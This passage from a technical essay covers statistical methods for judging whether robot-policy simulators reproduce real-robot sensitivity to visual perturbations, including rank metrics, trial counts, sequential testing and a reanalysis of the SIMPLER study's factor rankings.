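The two measures disagree on real data too. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* ranked five policies under visual perturbations. SIMPLER had a higher Spearman correlation with the real-robot ranking than REALM (0.7 against 0.6), but a worse MMRV (0.102 against 0.046). REALM misordered more pairs of policies, but the policies in those pairs had similar real success rates. SIMPLER ranked GR00T N1.6 second when it was fourth on the robot, placing it above policies that had done clearly better.

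MMRV's own weakness is that it ignores the margins between simulated rates. In the example, a simulator with rates of 52%, 51%, 50%, 49% and 48%, in the right order, would score a perfect 0, even though a rerun with new random seeds could easily change the order. Reversing a pair by one simulated point also gets the same penalty as reversing it by forty. Li and colleagues report Pearson r alongside MMRV, and *SimFoundry* does the same because the two measure different things.

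MMRV depends on which items are compared. If the team adds a harmless sixth factor that both lists rank last, simulator U's MMRV falls from 0.064 to 0.053 even though the simulator is no better. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* gives the range of MMRV as 0 to 1, but the real rates limit it to a much lower maximum. In the five-factor example, a complete reversal scores 0.376. With real rates of 90%, 85% and 80%, it scores 0.083, which looks excellent out of context. A team that reports MMRV should also report what a complete reversal would score on its data.

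Because MMRV keeps only the largest violation for each factor, one large error can bring it close to its maximum. If a simulator ranks the camera, the most harmful factor, as the least harmful and orders the other four correctly, its MMRV is 0.364, almost as high as for the full reversal. Its Spearman correlation is 0 and its Kendall τ is 0.2. MMRV's penalty seems reasonable to me for finding the worst factor but too harsh for ordering all five.

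Weak policies produce many ties at 0% success, so the method for handling ties should be chosen in advance. Spearman's correlation normally gives tied factors their average rank, which means the short formula above no longer holds exactly. The τ-b version of Kendall's τ corrects for ties. *YUBI-Real2Sim* counts a simulated tie as a wrong answer. When two factors tie in simulation, MMRV as written penalizes only the one with the lower real success rate, so a simulator that gave all five factors the same success rate would score 0.188, half the score of a full reversal.

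### Signs and scales

R² does not show the direction of a relationship. If the real rates are 90%, 85% and 80% and the simulated rates are 80%, 85% and 90%, the simulator has the order backwards. Pearson r is −1, but R² is 1. A reader who sees only R², the statistic used in THE COLOSSEUM (Pumacay et al.), needs a plot or the sign of the slope to tell whether the relationship is positive or negative.

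Absolute changes cause a similar problem. Suppose a policy on a real robot succeeds 60% of the time in the nominal condition. A brighter lamp raises that to 72%, distractors lower it to 52%, and a new tablecloth lowers it to 57%. The absolute changes are 12, 8 and 3 points, so the lamp ranks as the most harmful factor although it is the only one that helped. If the lamp lowered success by 12 points in simulation, its absolute changes in the two settings would match exactly despite the opposite effects. This caution applies to the factor tables in Li and colleagues' study, which list absolute changes.

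Taking absolute values also changes what an average over several versions of a factor means. If one new lamp adds 10 points and another removes 10, the average signed change is 0 and the average absolute change is 10. The absolute average shows that lighting affects the policy, but not that changing the lighting hurts on average. The two averages should have separate columns.

Drops in percentage points and drops as a share of the nominal rate can order the factors differently when a team averages over tasks with different nominal rates, as with these two tasks:

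| | Task 1 (nominal 90%) | Task 2 (nominal 10%) | Average drop in points | Average drop as a share of nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | 60% | 10% | 15 | 17% |
| Distractors | 85% | 0% | 7.5 | 53% |

The light is twice as harmful as the distractors when measured in points lost, but a third as harmful when measured as a share of the nominal success rate. The whole reversal comes from the second task, where the policy's nominal success rate was only 10%. Distractors reduced it to 0%, which is a 100% loss but only two fewer successes in 20 trials. Tasks like this can also make simulation and reality disagree when a perturbation lowers success by the same number of points in both. If the simulated nominal rate on task 2 were 20% and distractors again lowered success by 10 points, the share lost would be 50% in simulation and 100% on the robot.

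Points are the better default. A team should also decide before testing what nominal success rate a task needs in order to count.

*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of learning robot skills from videos of people. It measured the gain from the videos as a change in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate, because raw differences shrink when a success rate is already near its limit. Going from 90% to 95% then counts for about as much as going from 5% to 10%. Log-odds would suit sensitivities for the same reason, but they are undefined at 0% and 100%. Two of the four methods in the benchmark never completed the hardest task. A team with such results would have to add a small correction to every count, such as half a success and half a failure.

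The 0-to-1 rescaling in *A Practical Recipe* follows this formula:

I_f = (p_best − p_f) / (p_best − p_worst)

Rescaling each policy's success rates so that the highest becomes 0 and the lowest becomes 1 removes differences in overall level between policies, and between simulation and the robot. It also removes the size of the effects. A policy with rates of 80%, 50% and 20% under three perturbations gets the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and so does a policy with 61%, 60% and 59%, even though the effects of its three perturbations are practically indistinguishable. The original rates should therefore be reported next to the rescaled ones.

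### Pooling several policies

The most misleading number in this field, in my judgement, is a correlation over points from several policies thrown together. Two policies under three factors are enough to show why:

| Success rate | Policy A, real | Policy A, simulated | Policy B, real | Policy B, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Factor 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
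| Factor 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Within each policy r is −1, because the simulator has the factors exactly backwards. Over all six points together, r is 0.96.

The correlation of 0.96 comes entirely from the simulator correctly showing that policy A is much better than policy B. Both lists average 0.55, with A averaging 0.30 above that and B 0.30 below. This difference between the policies contributes 6 × 0.30² = 0.54 to the numerator, and the differences between factors contribute −0.01. The denominator is 0.54 + 0.01, so r = 0.53/0.55 ≈ 0.96.

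Rank measures help only partly. The pooled Spearman correlation (0.54) and Kendall τ (0.2) are both still positive because most pairs consist of one point from A and one from B. The pooled MMRV is 0.083, the same as within each policy. This is the worst score a simulator could get within either policy, although it looks good.

Subtracting each policy's nominal success rate before pooling removes much of the problem, but not always all of it. If one policy loses 40 to 50 points under every factor and another loses 0 to 10, the sensitivities form two clusters, as the success rates did, and the pooled r can be high even when simulation ranks the factors wrongly for both policies.

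Averaging over the policies first is no safer, because it can hide disagreement about each policy. Suppose that on the robot, a dimmer light lowers policy A's score by 30 points and a moved camera lowers it by 14, while the drops for policy B are 10 and 30. In simulation, the drops are 10 and 30 for A and 30 and 14 for B. Simulation ranks the two perturbations in the wrong order for both policies, yet the average drops are 20 for the light and 22 for the camera both in simulation and on the robot.

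Pooling results across tasks gives more data points. Xiao and colleagues tested four methods on four tasks. Across the 16 method-task pairs, they report an r of 0.89, a Spearman correlation of 0.85 and an MMRV of 0.06. But some tasks were far harder than others. In simulation, the four methods averaged 65% success on putting a mug on a plate and 13% on fitting a ring over a peg. A simulator that reproduced only this difference in difficulty would get a high pooled r without ranking the methods correctly on any task.

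*ReVeal* (2026), which compares ways of reconstructing real scenes in simulation, computes MMRV over pooled task-policy pairs. The score therefore also depends on whether simulation correctly orders one policy on an easy task against another policy on a hard one. That comparison isn't needed to choose a policy or decide which weakness to fix.

A better way to use all the data comes from psychology, where researchers often measure the same people several times. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe a method that fits parallel lines, one per person, with a shared slope and separate starting heights. The correlation is

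r_rm = ± √( SS_measure / (SS_measure + SS_error) )

where SS_measure is the variation that the shared slope explains, SS_error is what remains around the lines, and the sign is the sign of the slope. With policies as the people and factors as the repeated measurements, the same number comes from subtracting each policy's own averages from its real and simulated rates and computing Pearson r on what is left. For policies A and B it is −1.

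Bakdash and Marusich also show the opposite error, in which averaging hides a correlation. In their invented data, ten people with five measurements each have a repeated measures correlation of 0.96, but the correlation between their averages is 0.13. Repeated measures correlation still measures a straight-line fit, gives more weight to policies whose factors vary widely, and may be near zero if the simulator is right about one policy and wrong about another. So it can summarise the separate results for each policy, but it can't replace them.

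### Choosing a measure

| What the team wants to know | Measure |
|---|---|
| Are the factors in the right order? | Spearman ρ or Kendall τ |
| Did simulation find the factors to fix first? | Top-k overlap |
| How much do the ordering mistakes matter on the robot? | MMRV, next to the score for a full reversal |
| Do larger simulated drops go with proportionally larger real ones? | Pearson r |
| Are the sizes of the drops right? | Mean absolute error and mean bias error of the sensitivities |

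R² isn't in the table because r contains everything it does and the sign as well.

A team should compute these measures across factors within each policy, and publish every factor's simulated and real sensitivity with its sign. With five factors and three policies, that makes a 15-row table from which readers can check any of the measures. To test whether the same factors hurt most, I would lead with top-k overlap and Spearman's correlation for each policy, and use MMRV to see whether the ranking mistakes were serious. If a single number is needed, the average of the within-policy correlations is easy to explain. The lowest correlation should be reported with it, since an average of 0.5 could mean two policies at 0.5 or one at 1 and one at 0. With only a few factors and the usual number of real trials, sampling noise can change any of these numbers a lot.

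## How many robot trials a ranking needs

Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time in dimmer light and 70% of the time with distractors on the table, and a team runs 24 robot trials under each condition. It should see about 19 successes in dimmer light and 17 with distractors, but chance can easily move each count up or down by two. In roughly one such experiment out of six, the distractors will look less harmful than the dimmer light, and in another one out of ten the two will tie.

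### Standard errors and the cost of a small gap

If the true success rate is p and the n trials are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About two measurements in three land within one standard error of the true rate, and 95% land within two. With 24 trials the standard error is 0.08 at a true rate of 0.80 and 0.09 at 0.70. The gap between two measured rates is noisier than either rate:

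SE of the gap = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here that is √(0.16/24 + 0.21/24) = 0.12, which is larger than the gap of 0.10 the team wants to detect.

By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference and detect a real difference 80% of the time (its "power"). The number of trials this takes for each factor is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

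For success rates of 0.80 and 0.70, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 trials per factor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives 356 for rates of 0.60 and 0.70, where outcomes vary more because the rates are nearer to one half. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a factor that lowers the success rate by 50 points takes 1/25 as many trials as detecting one that lowers it by 10.

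| True success rates | Trials per factor for 80% power | Chance that 24 trials per factor give the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 34% |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 21% |
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 6% |
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 1% |
| 80% and 30% | 12 | under 0.1% |

The last column counts a tie as half an error. The formula is an approximation that is too optimistic for small samples, and the usual corrections raise the 12 in the bottom row to between 15 and 20.

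The simple standard error also fails at the extremes. A policy that succeeds in 10 of 10 trials has a calculated standard error of zero, although its true rate could well be 80%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the measured rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the results for 10 trials. Ten successes give an interval of 72% to 100%, eight give 49% to 94%, and three give 11% to 60%. Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 trials per task in RoboLab, which narrows the margin on one rate to about ±10 points. The margin on the gap between two such rates is still about ±14 points, so 100 trials will often fail to separate two factors that are 10 points apart.

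### What a modest budget can settle

Results from real experiments roughly match the formula. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested one spill-cleaning policy with familiar objects and then with a checkered towel and a taller, differently coloured mug. Success fell from 80% to 28%, and their statistical tests needed only 7 to 14 trials of each condition to confirm a drop. In a second experiment, Octo-Base had to put a carrot on a plate, and it succeeded 68% of the time when distractors were present in 20% of trials and 59% of the time when they were present in 40%. After 100 trials of each condition, no test detected a difference, and they estimate that it would take about 500 if those were the true rates.

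The second experiment made the problem harder by mixing trials with and without distractors. Taken at face value, the two results imply a success rate of about 77% without distractors and 32% with them, a gap that about 20 trials of each kind could have shown. The mixing shrank the measured gap to a fifth of that size. A team that wants to rank factors should apply a factor in every trial meant to test it.

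If the five real-robot rates from the earlier invented example (76%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 30%) were the true rates and each factor got 20 trials, the moved camera would come out worst about nine times in ten. The light and the distractors, whose true rates are six points apart, would come out in the wrong order one time in three. On average, 1.2 of the ten pairs of factors would be in the wrong order, so a simulator that matched the true rates exactly would have an average Kendall τ of about 0.75 against the robot data.

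When the simulator and the robot disagree about two mild factors, the simulator may be right and the robot result may be due to chance. If they disagree about a factor that causes a 50-point drop, something is wrong with the simulator or with the match between the two tests. Ranking all five factors reliably is usually impractical. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the ten pairs at 5% or less, a team can allow each pair only a 0.5% chance. If neighbouring factors differ by 10 points, that requires about 490 trials per factor. At RoboDojo's pace of a little over a minute per trial, testing one policy on all five factors would take 46 hours without a break.

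Even far larger datasets can fail to separate policies with similar scores. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed results from RoboArena, a real-robot benchmark shared between several laboratories. After 5,106 evaluations of seven policies, its method identified the two weakest, with average scores of 0.35 and 0.05, but could not separate the other five, whose scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46.

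### Trials that are not independent

The formulas above assume that trials are independent, but robot trials often aren't. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) ran a shirt-folding policy five times from each of five starting conditions. It succeeded in all 15 trials from three of the conditions and in 3 of the 10 trials from the other two, for an overall success rate of 72%. If one of the three easy conditions had been as hard as the other two, the policy would have succeeded about 58% of the time.

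Statisticians call such groups clusters. The number of independent trials that clustered trials are worth is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

where m is the number of trials per cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between clusters. For the shirt policy the ICC is about 0.6, so its 25 trials are worth about seven when the claim is about starting conditions in general. Twenty-five different starts would have been far more informative.

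Trials are also clustered by object. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, points out that the number of objects is what matters for claims about unseen objects. Matching by type therefore needs several tablecloths, and extra trials on one can't replace them.

Clustering trials by day may be the worst kind of clustering. After someone reorganised the laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran the shirt policy from four of the same starts and got 0 successes in 8 trials, where they had earlier got 13 in 20. If they had been ranking factors and had run the lighting trials before the reorganisation and the distractor trials after it, distractors would have looked very harmful. Testers will want to finish all the camera trials in one afternoon because remounting a camera takes time. It is safer to spread each factor over at least two sessions and include some nominal trials in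 each session.

Continuous testing without resets creates another kind of dependence, because each job starts from whatever state the last one left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robot tasks, recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or modelling the dependence between jobs. It also warns that the standard corrections for clustering are unreliable with only a few runs.

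More trials can't reduce the variation between training runs. The TRI LBM Team (2025) acknowledge in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* that their intervals describe one trained policy and leave out differences between runs. This variation matters most for designs that train separate policies for simulation and for the robot.

### Using the same starts for every factor

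Hard and easy starting conditions do much less damage to a ranking if every factor uses the same ones. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and c is the correlation between the outcomes of matched trials, the squared standard error of the gap becomes

[ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2c √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ) ] / n

If paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing success rates of 0.80 and 0.70 takes about 150 trials instead of 290. In simulation, pairing only requires reusing the random seeds. On the robot, the TRI LBM Team showed the operator the desired starting scene laid over the live camera image, and the operator moved the objects until the two matched. The team then ran every policy from that start, in random order, before setting up the next scene. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running.

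A factor test can follow most of this procedure but can't be blinded, because anyone can see that the tablecloth has changed. This makes written success criteria more important. Trials that vary object pose are also harder to pair, because the starting positions themselves change, but a team can shift every marked position by the same distance and pair each shifted position with its original.

### Judging the agreement score

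A simulator may match the robot's ranking perfectly by luck. Five factors have 120 possible orders, so a simulator that ordered them at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the robot's order exactly and a 5 in 120 chance of reaching a Spearman correlation of 0.9 or more. With three factors, the chance of an exact match rises to 1 in 6. Testing more policies helps less than it seems to, because a fixed guess such as "the camera is always worst" could also do well on all of them. Such a guess, written down before testing, is a harder baseline to beat than a random order.

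At the other end of the scale, the best score a simulator can achieve is usually below 1, because the robot data are noisy. This upper limit is called the noise ceiling, and a team can estimate it from its own robot trials:

1. Split each factor's trials at random into two halves.
2. Compute the success rates from each half and correlate the two lists.
3. Repeat for many random splits and average the correlations.

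In the five-factor example with 20 trials each, the average Pearson r between halves would be about 0.60. This understates the agreement between full sets, because each half contains only 10 trials. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), estimates that two full sets of 20 trials would correlate at 0.75. A simulator with thousands of trials adds almost no noise, so the highest r to expect between it and the real-robot results is the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87. A simulator with an r of 0.80 is therefore close to the expected maximum. These corrections apply to Pearson r and are only approximate for rank correlations.

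With five factors, the ceiling is only a rough estimate. If it is near zero, the robot data can't be used to rank the factors, and a low score for the simulator is uninformative. The halves should also come from different sessions where possible. If both contain trials from the same unusual afternoon, that afternoon's quirks will affect both halves and make the ceiling look too high.

A bootstrap estimates how uncertain the agreement score is. For each factor, a program draws 20 trials with replacement from the 20 that the robot ran, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the simulated trials, recomputes the rates and the rank correlation, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting correlations form a 95% interval for the score. If trials are clustered by starting condition or session, the program should draw whole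 clusters. It should keep all five factors in every resample, because the team chose them on purpose and drawing duplicates would create ties.

Suppose the robot succeeded 15 times out of 20 in dimmer light and 14 times out of 20 with distractors. The two factors will swap order in about 30% of the resamples and tie in another 13%, which will widen the interval for the rank correlation. A factor with 0 successes in 20 needs a different method, because every resample also has 0 successes and resampling therefore shows no uncertainty in the rate. One solution is to draw the rate from the Bayesian distribution that Kress-Gazit and colleagues use for single policies. With k successes in n trials and a uniform prior, this is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1.

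### Stopping early

An ordinary significance test is no longer valid if the tester stops when the results look convincing, such as after eight failures in a row under one factor, or adds trials when they don't. Each extra look at the results is another chance for a false alarm. When Snyder, Hancock and colleagues simulated this with Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, the false alarm rate exceeded the 5% limit.

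Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. One such test, STEP, requires the team to set a maximum number of trials in advance and spreads the permitted 5% false-positive risk over all the possible stopping points. It used up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. A high maximum delays the decision only slightly. In the spill-cleaning comparison, raising it from 50 to 500 moved STEP's decision from trial 8 to trial 13.

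A newer test, N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Binary Success*, works like a series of bets. It starts with a value X of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

X ← X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ is the result under the factor that the team suspects is milder, r₀ is the result under the other, and ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. With ξ fixed at 0.5, X grows by half when only the first trial succeeds, halves when only the second does, and otherwise stays the same. The test declares a difference when X reaches 20, which takes eight wins without a loss. If the first factor is not really milder, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. (The real method adjusts ξ as results come in.)

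### Graded scores

N-SCORE also accepts scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. Yang and colleagues propose the same kind of score for simulation benchmarks. Success-or-failure scores have the largest variance of any such scores with the same average, so partial credit usually makes each trial more informative.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues compared success-or-failure results with graded scores on robot data from the TRI LBM Team, which had 50 trials for each of two policies on each of five long tasks, or 500 in all. STEP needed 376 trials using only success or failure, while N-SCORE needed 286 using graded scores. On apple-cutting, success rates did not separate the policies after 50 trials per policy, but graded scores did after 29. Neither method could separate the policies on fitting a bicycle brake rotor.

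Graded scores can change a ranking as well as make it more precise. One pancake-flipping policy that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but completed the whole task in only 4. A perturbation with that effect would look mild on a graded score and severe on success rate, so a team should decide beforehand which measure to rank by. The scoring steps must also be the same in simulation and on the robot. More detailed scoring brings more mistakes. When other reviewers rechecked about a quarter of the TRI LBM Team's robot trials, they disagreed with 2.3% of the success verdicts and 6.3% of the answers to the detailed questions.

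### Spending trials where they matter

*AnyRank* extends sequential testing to whole rankings. It compares all pairs, gives more trials to those whose order is still unclear, and leaves them tied if the budget runs out first. The user sets the maximum chance of any wrong ordering, which was 10% in the experiments. Badithela and colleagues needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than with the standard correction for multiple comparisons. They developed the method to rank policies, but it should also work for ranking perturbation factors on a single policy.

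It can also use a simulator's predictions to decide how to divide the permitted error among the pairs. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are wrong, so a team could use the same simulator it is testing. This may remove few trials, however. For a towel-folding task, a learned video model whose predictions correlated with the real results at r = 0.89 cut the total from 204 trials to 195. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) goes further and combines a few real trials with many simulated ones in a single estimate, which bears on when simulation can replace the robot.

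Choosing what to fix doesn't require a full ranking, which would use most of the trials to separate mild factors from each other. It is more efficient to run about 10 trials per factor, drop the factors that are clearly mild, and use the remaining trials on the two or three that might be the worst.

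## The SIMPLER study: five visual changes, two robot policies

The SIMPLER study was probably the first detailed test of this question on policies trained with real demonstrations. Li and colleagues changed five visual properties of the scene in SIMPLER, measured how much each change affected two policies, and compared the results with performance drops that Xie and colleagues had already measured on a real robot.

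### The robot results

The robot had a mobile base, a seven-jointed arm, a two-fingered gripper and cameras in its head. In each of six tasks, it stood at a cabinet top and had to pick up the object named in an instruction, such as "pick pepsi can", from among several others. The policy used RT-1, a neural network architecture that takes the last six camera images and the instruction and outputs the next movement. It learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills. Only 35.2% of the demonstrations came from the same setting as the tests, and the robot held its head at the same angle in every demonstration.

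Xie and colleagues changed the lighting with bright LED lamps behind coloured filters, and swapped the distractors for new objects. They changed the table texture by covering the cabinet top with patterned paper, and the background by putting the same paper on an acrylic wall behind the cabinet. They changed the camera pose by turning the robot's head. Each factor had two or three variants. They ran 12 trials per variant, two for each of the six tasks, and shuffled the objects between the two. The rates in the table are averages over each factor's variants.

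| Factor | Variants | Successes | Success rate | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | 1 | 11 of 12 | 91.7% | |
| Background | 3 | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 2.8 |
| Lighting | 2 | 20 of 24 | 83.3% | 8.3 |
| Distractors | 3 | 29 of 36 | 80.6% | 11.1 |
| Table texture | 3 | 19 of 36 | 52.8% | 38.9 |
| Camera pose | 2 | 11 of 24 | 45.8% | 45.8 |

The success counts are inferred from the percentages and the number of variants, and the nominal count assumes 12 trials.

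In these trials, camera pose and table texture clearly lowered success more than the other three factors did, but the order within each group could easily be chance. Table texture lowered success by 28 points more than distractors did, with a standard error of about 11. Camera pose and table texture are 7 points apart, with a standard error of 13. Lighting and distractors are 2.8 points apart, with a standard error of about 10, and one more failure under the new lights would have reversed their order.

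The training data partly explain this, since they showed the table against many backgrounds but from only one head angle. The data can also change how much a factor hurts. Xie and colleagues trained one policy only on demonstrations from the test setting and another on the same number drawn from all settings. The two did about equally well under most changes, but with new distractors the first succeeded 75.0% of the time and the second 44.4%.

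The robot tests also paired a new table texture with a second change. Success was 55.6% with a new background added and 50.0% with new distractors added, compared with 52.8% for the new table texture alone. This fits the simulated finding that most pairs of factors do about as much harm as the worse factor alone.

### Factor World

Xie and colleagues also built a simulated benchmark, Factor World, which adds 11 adjustable factors to 19 tasks from the existing Meta-World benchmark. They used three of the tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block from one bin to another, and opening a door. The policies were small image networks trained on a scripted expert's demonstrations, so neither the robot nor the RT-1 policy appears in these simulations.

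Each policy trained in 5, 20, 50 or 100 environments, which differed in all the factors under study. It was then tested on 100 new values of one factor at a time. The results are averages over three tasks and five training runs per task. As on the robot, new backgrounds, distractors and lighting hurt less than new table textures and camera positions. But new backgrounds hurt more than distractors or lighting in Factor World and hurt least on the robot. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because the robot's demonstrations contained unusually varied backgrounds. They write in their abstract that the order of difficulty is consistent across simulation and the robot, but this holds only for the split between the easier and harder groups, not for the full ranking of the five factors.

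Factor World also covered two factors that the robot tests left out. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions, and new table positions were about as hard as new table textures. The largest gap fell from 40 points with 5 training environments to under 10 with 100. Factor World therefore supports a general claim about which changes are hard for imitation learning, but it can't show whether a simulator would reveal the weaknesses of one particular policy.

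### The same kinds of change in SIMPLER

Li and colleagues addressed that question by running two RT-1 policies in simulation. Both were trained on real data, one with image augmentation and one without. Augmentation randomly alters the training images, and in the robot study it meant random crops and random changes to colour and brightness. The simulated tasks were picking up a Coke can, with 75 trials per variant, and "Move Near", in which the robot moves one object next to another, with 60 trials per variant. The simulator used the fully rendered scenes described earlier.

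The simulated changes resembled the physical ones only in type:

| Factor | On the robot | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Patterned paper on the wall | Different rooms |
| Lighting | LED lamps with coloured filters | Darker light, brighter light |
| Distractors | New objects replace the usual ones | Objects added (Coke can) or removed (Move Near) |
| Table texture | Patterned paper | One plain colour, one pattern |
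| Camera pose | Head turned | Camera pointed lower, higher |

The tasks differ too, because the robot study tested only picking. A perfect simulator could therefore have produced a somewhat different ranking.

These are the published effects, in percentage points, averaged over the two simulated tasks:

| Factor | Simulation, no augmentation | Robot, no augmentation | Simulation, augmentation | Robot, augmentation |
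|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distractors | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera pose | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

Without augmentation, the perturbations rank in the same order in simulation as on the real robot, with a Spearman's correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0. Pearson's r is lower, at 0.831, because the simulator shows barely a third of the performance drop from new table textures, though it reproduces the effect of camera changes almost exactly.

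With augmentation, r rises to 0.970, although the simulated and real orders agree slightly less. The simulator reverses the robot's order for lighting and distractors, and background and table texture tie on the robot. Spearman's correlation, with the tied factors sharing a rank, is 0.87. Li and colleagues list an MMRV of 0.041, but that is the size of the single ordering mistake. Averaging over the five factors, as their formula does, gives about 0.016.

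The SIMPLER study also concludes that the simulator captures the effect of training with augmentation. The table supports this for three of the five factors. In both simulation and the robot tests, the augmented policy was less sensitive to camera pose and distractors and more sensitive to the background. The simulated and robot results disagree on lighting and table texture. Augmentation made the largest difference on the robot for table texture, where the drop shrank from 38.9 to 16.7 points, while the simulated effect grew from 14.4 to 18.9.

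### Recalculating with signs

Li and colleagues give a signed formula for these effects, but their published simulated values are averages of absolute differences. This can be checked against the raw success rates, which they also list. In Move Near, the policy without augmentation succeeded 46.7% of the time in the nominal scene and 53.3% and 56.7% of the time with new backgrounds. The average rise is 8.3 percentage points, which matches the published background effect for this task.

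Of the 22 simulated results for background, lighting and distractors, 14 were better than the nominal result. The table below shows the signed averages, which are recalculated from the raw rates and don't appear in the SIMPLER paper. A minus sign means the change lowered success.

| Factor | No augmentation, published | No augmentation, signed | Augmentation, published | Augmentation, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
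| Background | 4.8 | +4 | 12.3 | −3 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | +6 | 7.5 | +4 |
| Distractors | 8.0 | +5 | 5.9 | +3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | −10 | 18.9 | −16 |
| Camera pose | 47.3 | −47 | 39.4 | −39 |

In simulation, the augmented policy's average background effect is 12.3 points using absolute changes but about 3 using signed changes. New backgrounds lowered its success by 15 points on the Coke can task and raised it by 9 in Move Near, so the signed changes partly cancel. On the real robot, new backgrounds lowered its success by 16.7 points.

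The rises are mostly in Move Near, where every change of background, lighting or distractors helped both policies. The nominal scene may partly explain this. The policies were trained on real images, so even the "unperturbed" rendering was unfamiliar, and a different one could well have suited them better. Chance is another possible explanation, since a rate of 46.7% from 60 trials has a standard error of about 6 points, and an unluckily low nominal result would make every perturbation look better.

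An unlucky nominal result can change an absolute ranking but not a signed one. If the policy without augmentation had succeeded five more times in the 60 nominal Move Near trials, the published method would have ranked lighting as more harmful than distractors, and the perfect match with the robot would have disappeared.

Distractors need separate treatment. The nominal Move Near scene already contains distractors, so Li and colleagues tested a version without them. Success rose by 13 points for one policy and 8 for the other, which suggests that clutter hurts. One could reasonably reverse the sign and count this as harm. However, the robot test replaced familiar distractors with unfamiliar ones, which is a different question from whether clutter matters at all. The choice of method changes the Spearman correlation between simulation and the robot considerably:

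| Method | No augmentation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute changes, as published | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Signed changes | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Signed, with the Move Near distractor change reversed | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Taking signs into account improves the agreement for one policy and worsens it for the other. Pearson r changes little, from 0.83 to 0.87 without augmentation and from 0.97 to 0.96 with it, because the camera change dominates the correlation in every version.

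Camera pose hurts both policies most, and table texture second most, under all three methods. This also holds for each of the four combinations of policy and task separately, using signed changes. The order of background, lighting and distractors isn't consistent across methods, but this tells us little because the robot trials didn't establish that order either. All three of these factors lowered success on the robot, but the simulation gives no good evidence that they do.

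Agreement on the top two factors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the robot study had already identified camera pose and table texture as the worst before Li and colleagues ran their simulations. Anyone who had read that study could have guessed this ranking without a simulator. A policy with an unusual weakness would provide a harder test. The augmented policy came close to having one, since new backgrounds hurt it as much as new table textures did on the robot. In simulation, the signed effects of those two changes were 3 and 16 points, respectively.

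#### Which robot policy is which?

Xie and colleagues attribute the real-robot drops of 2.8, 8.3, 11.1, 38.9 and 45.8 points to the policy trained with both kinds of augmentation, but Li and colleagues list the same five numbers for the policy without augmentation.

The labels on the robot columns in the SIMPLER comparison are probably right. Xie and colleagues write that random crops helped most with new camera poses and table textures, and the drops for those two factors are smaller in the column that SIMPLER labels as augmented. Ted Xiao and Chelsea Finn co-wrote both papers and may have known which data were which. If the columns are swapped, the published Spearman correlations fall from 1.00 and 0.87 to 0.56 and 0.60, and the effect of augmentation reverses in every robot comparison.

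In simulation, the factors rank in the same order for both policies: camera pose, table texture, background, distractors, lighting. The mix-up, if there was one, therefore doesn't affect the signed ranking.

### Plain and patterned tables

The simulator seems to match the robot better when the table-texture changes are split into plain colours and patterns. In simulation, new plain colours lowered success by 2% on average and new patterns by 24%, close to the drops of 4% and 25% that Li and colleagues found on the robot. Averaging the signed changes in the raw simulated success rates gives drops of about 1 and 25 points, so this comparison evidently did keep the signs.

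The difference between patterned and plain tablecloths is more useful than the factor ranking to a team deciding what data to collect, because it suggests that demonstrations on patterned tablecloths would help more than demonstrations on plain ones in new colours. If the simulated tests had used only the plain colour, table texture would have looked about as harmless as the three mild factors.

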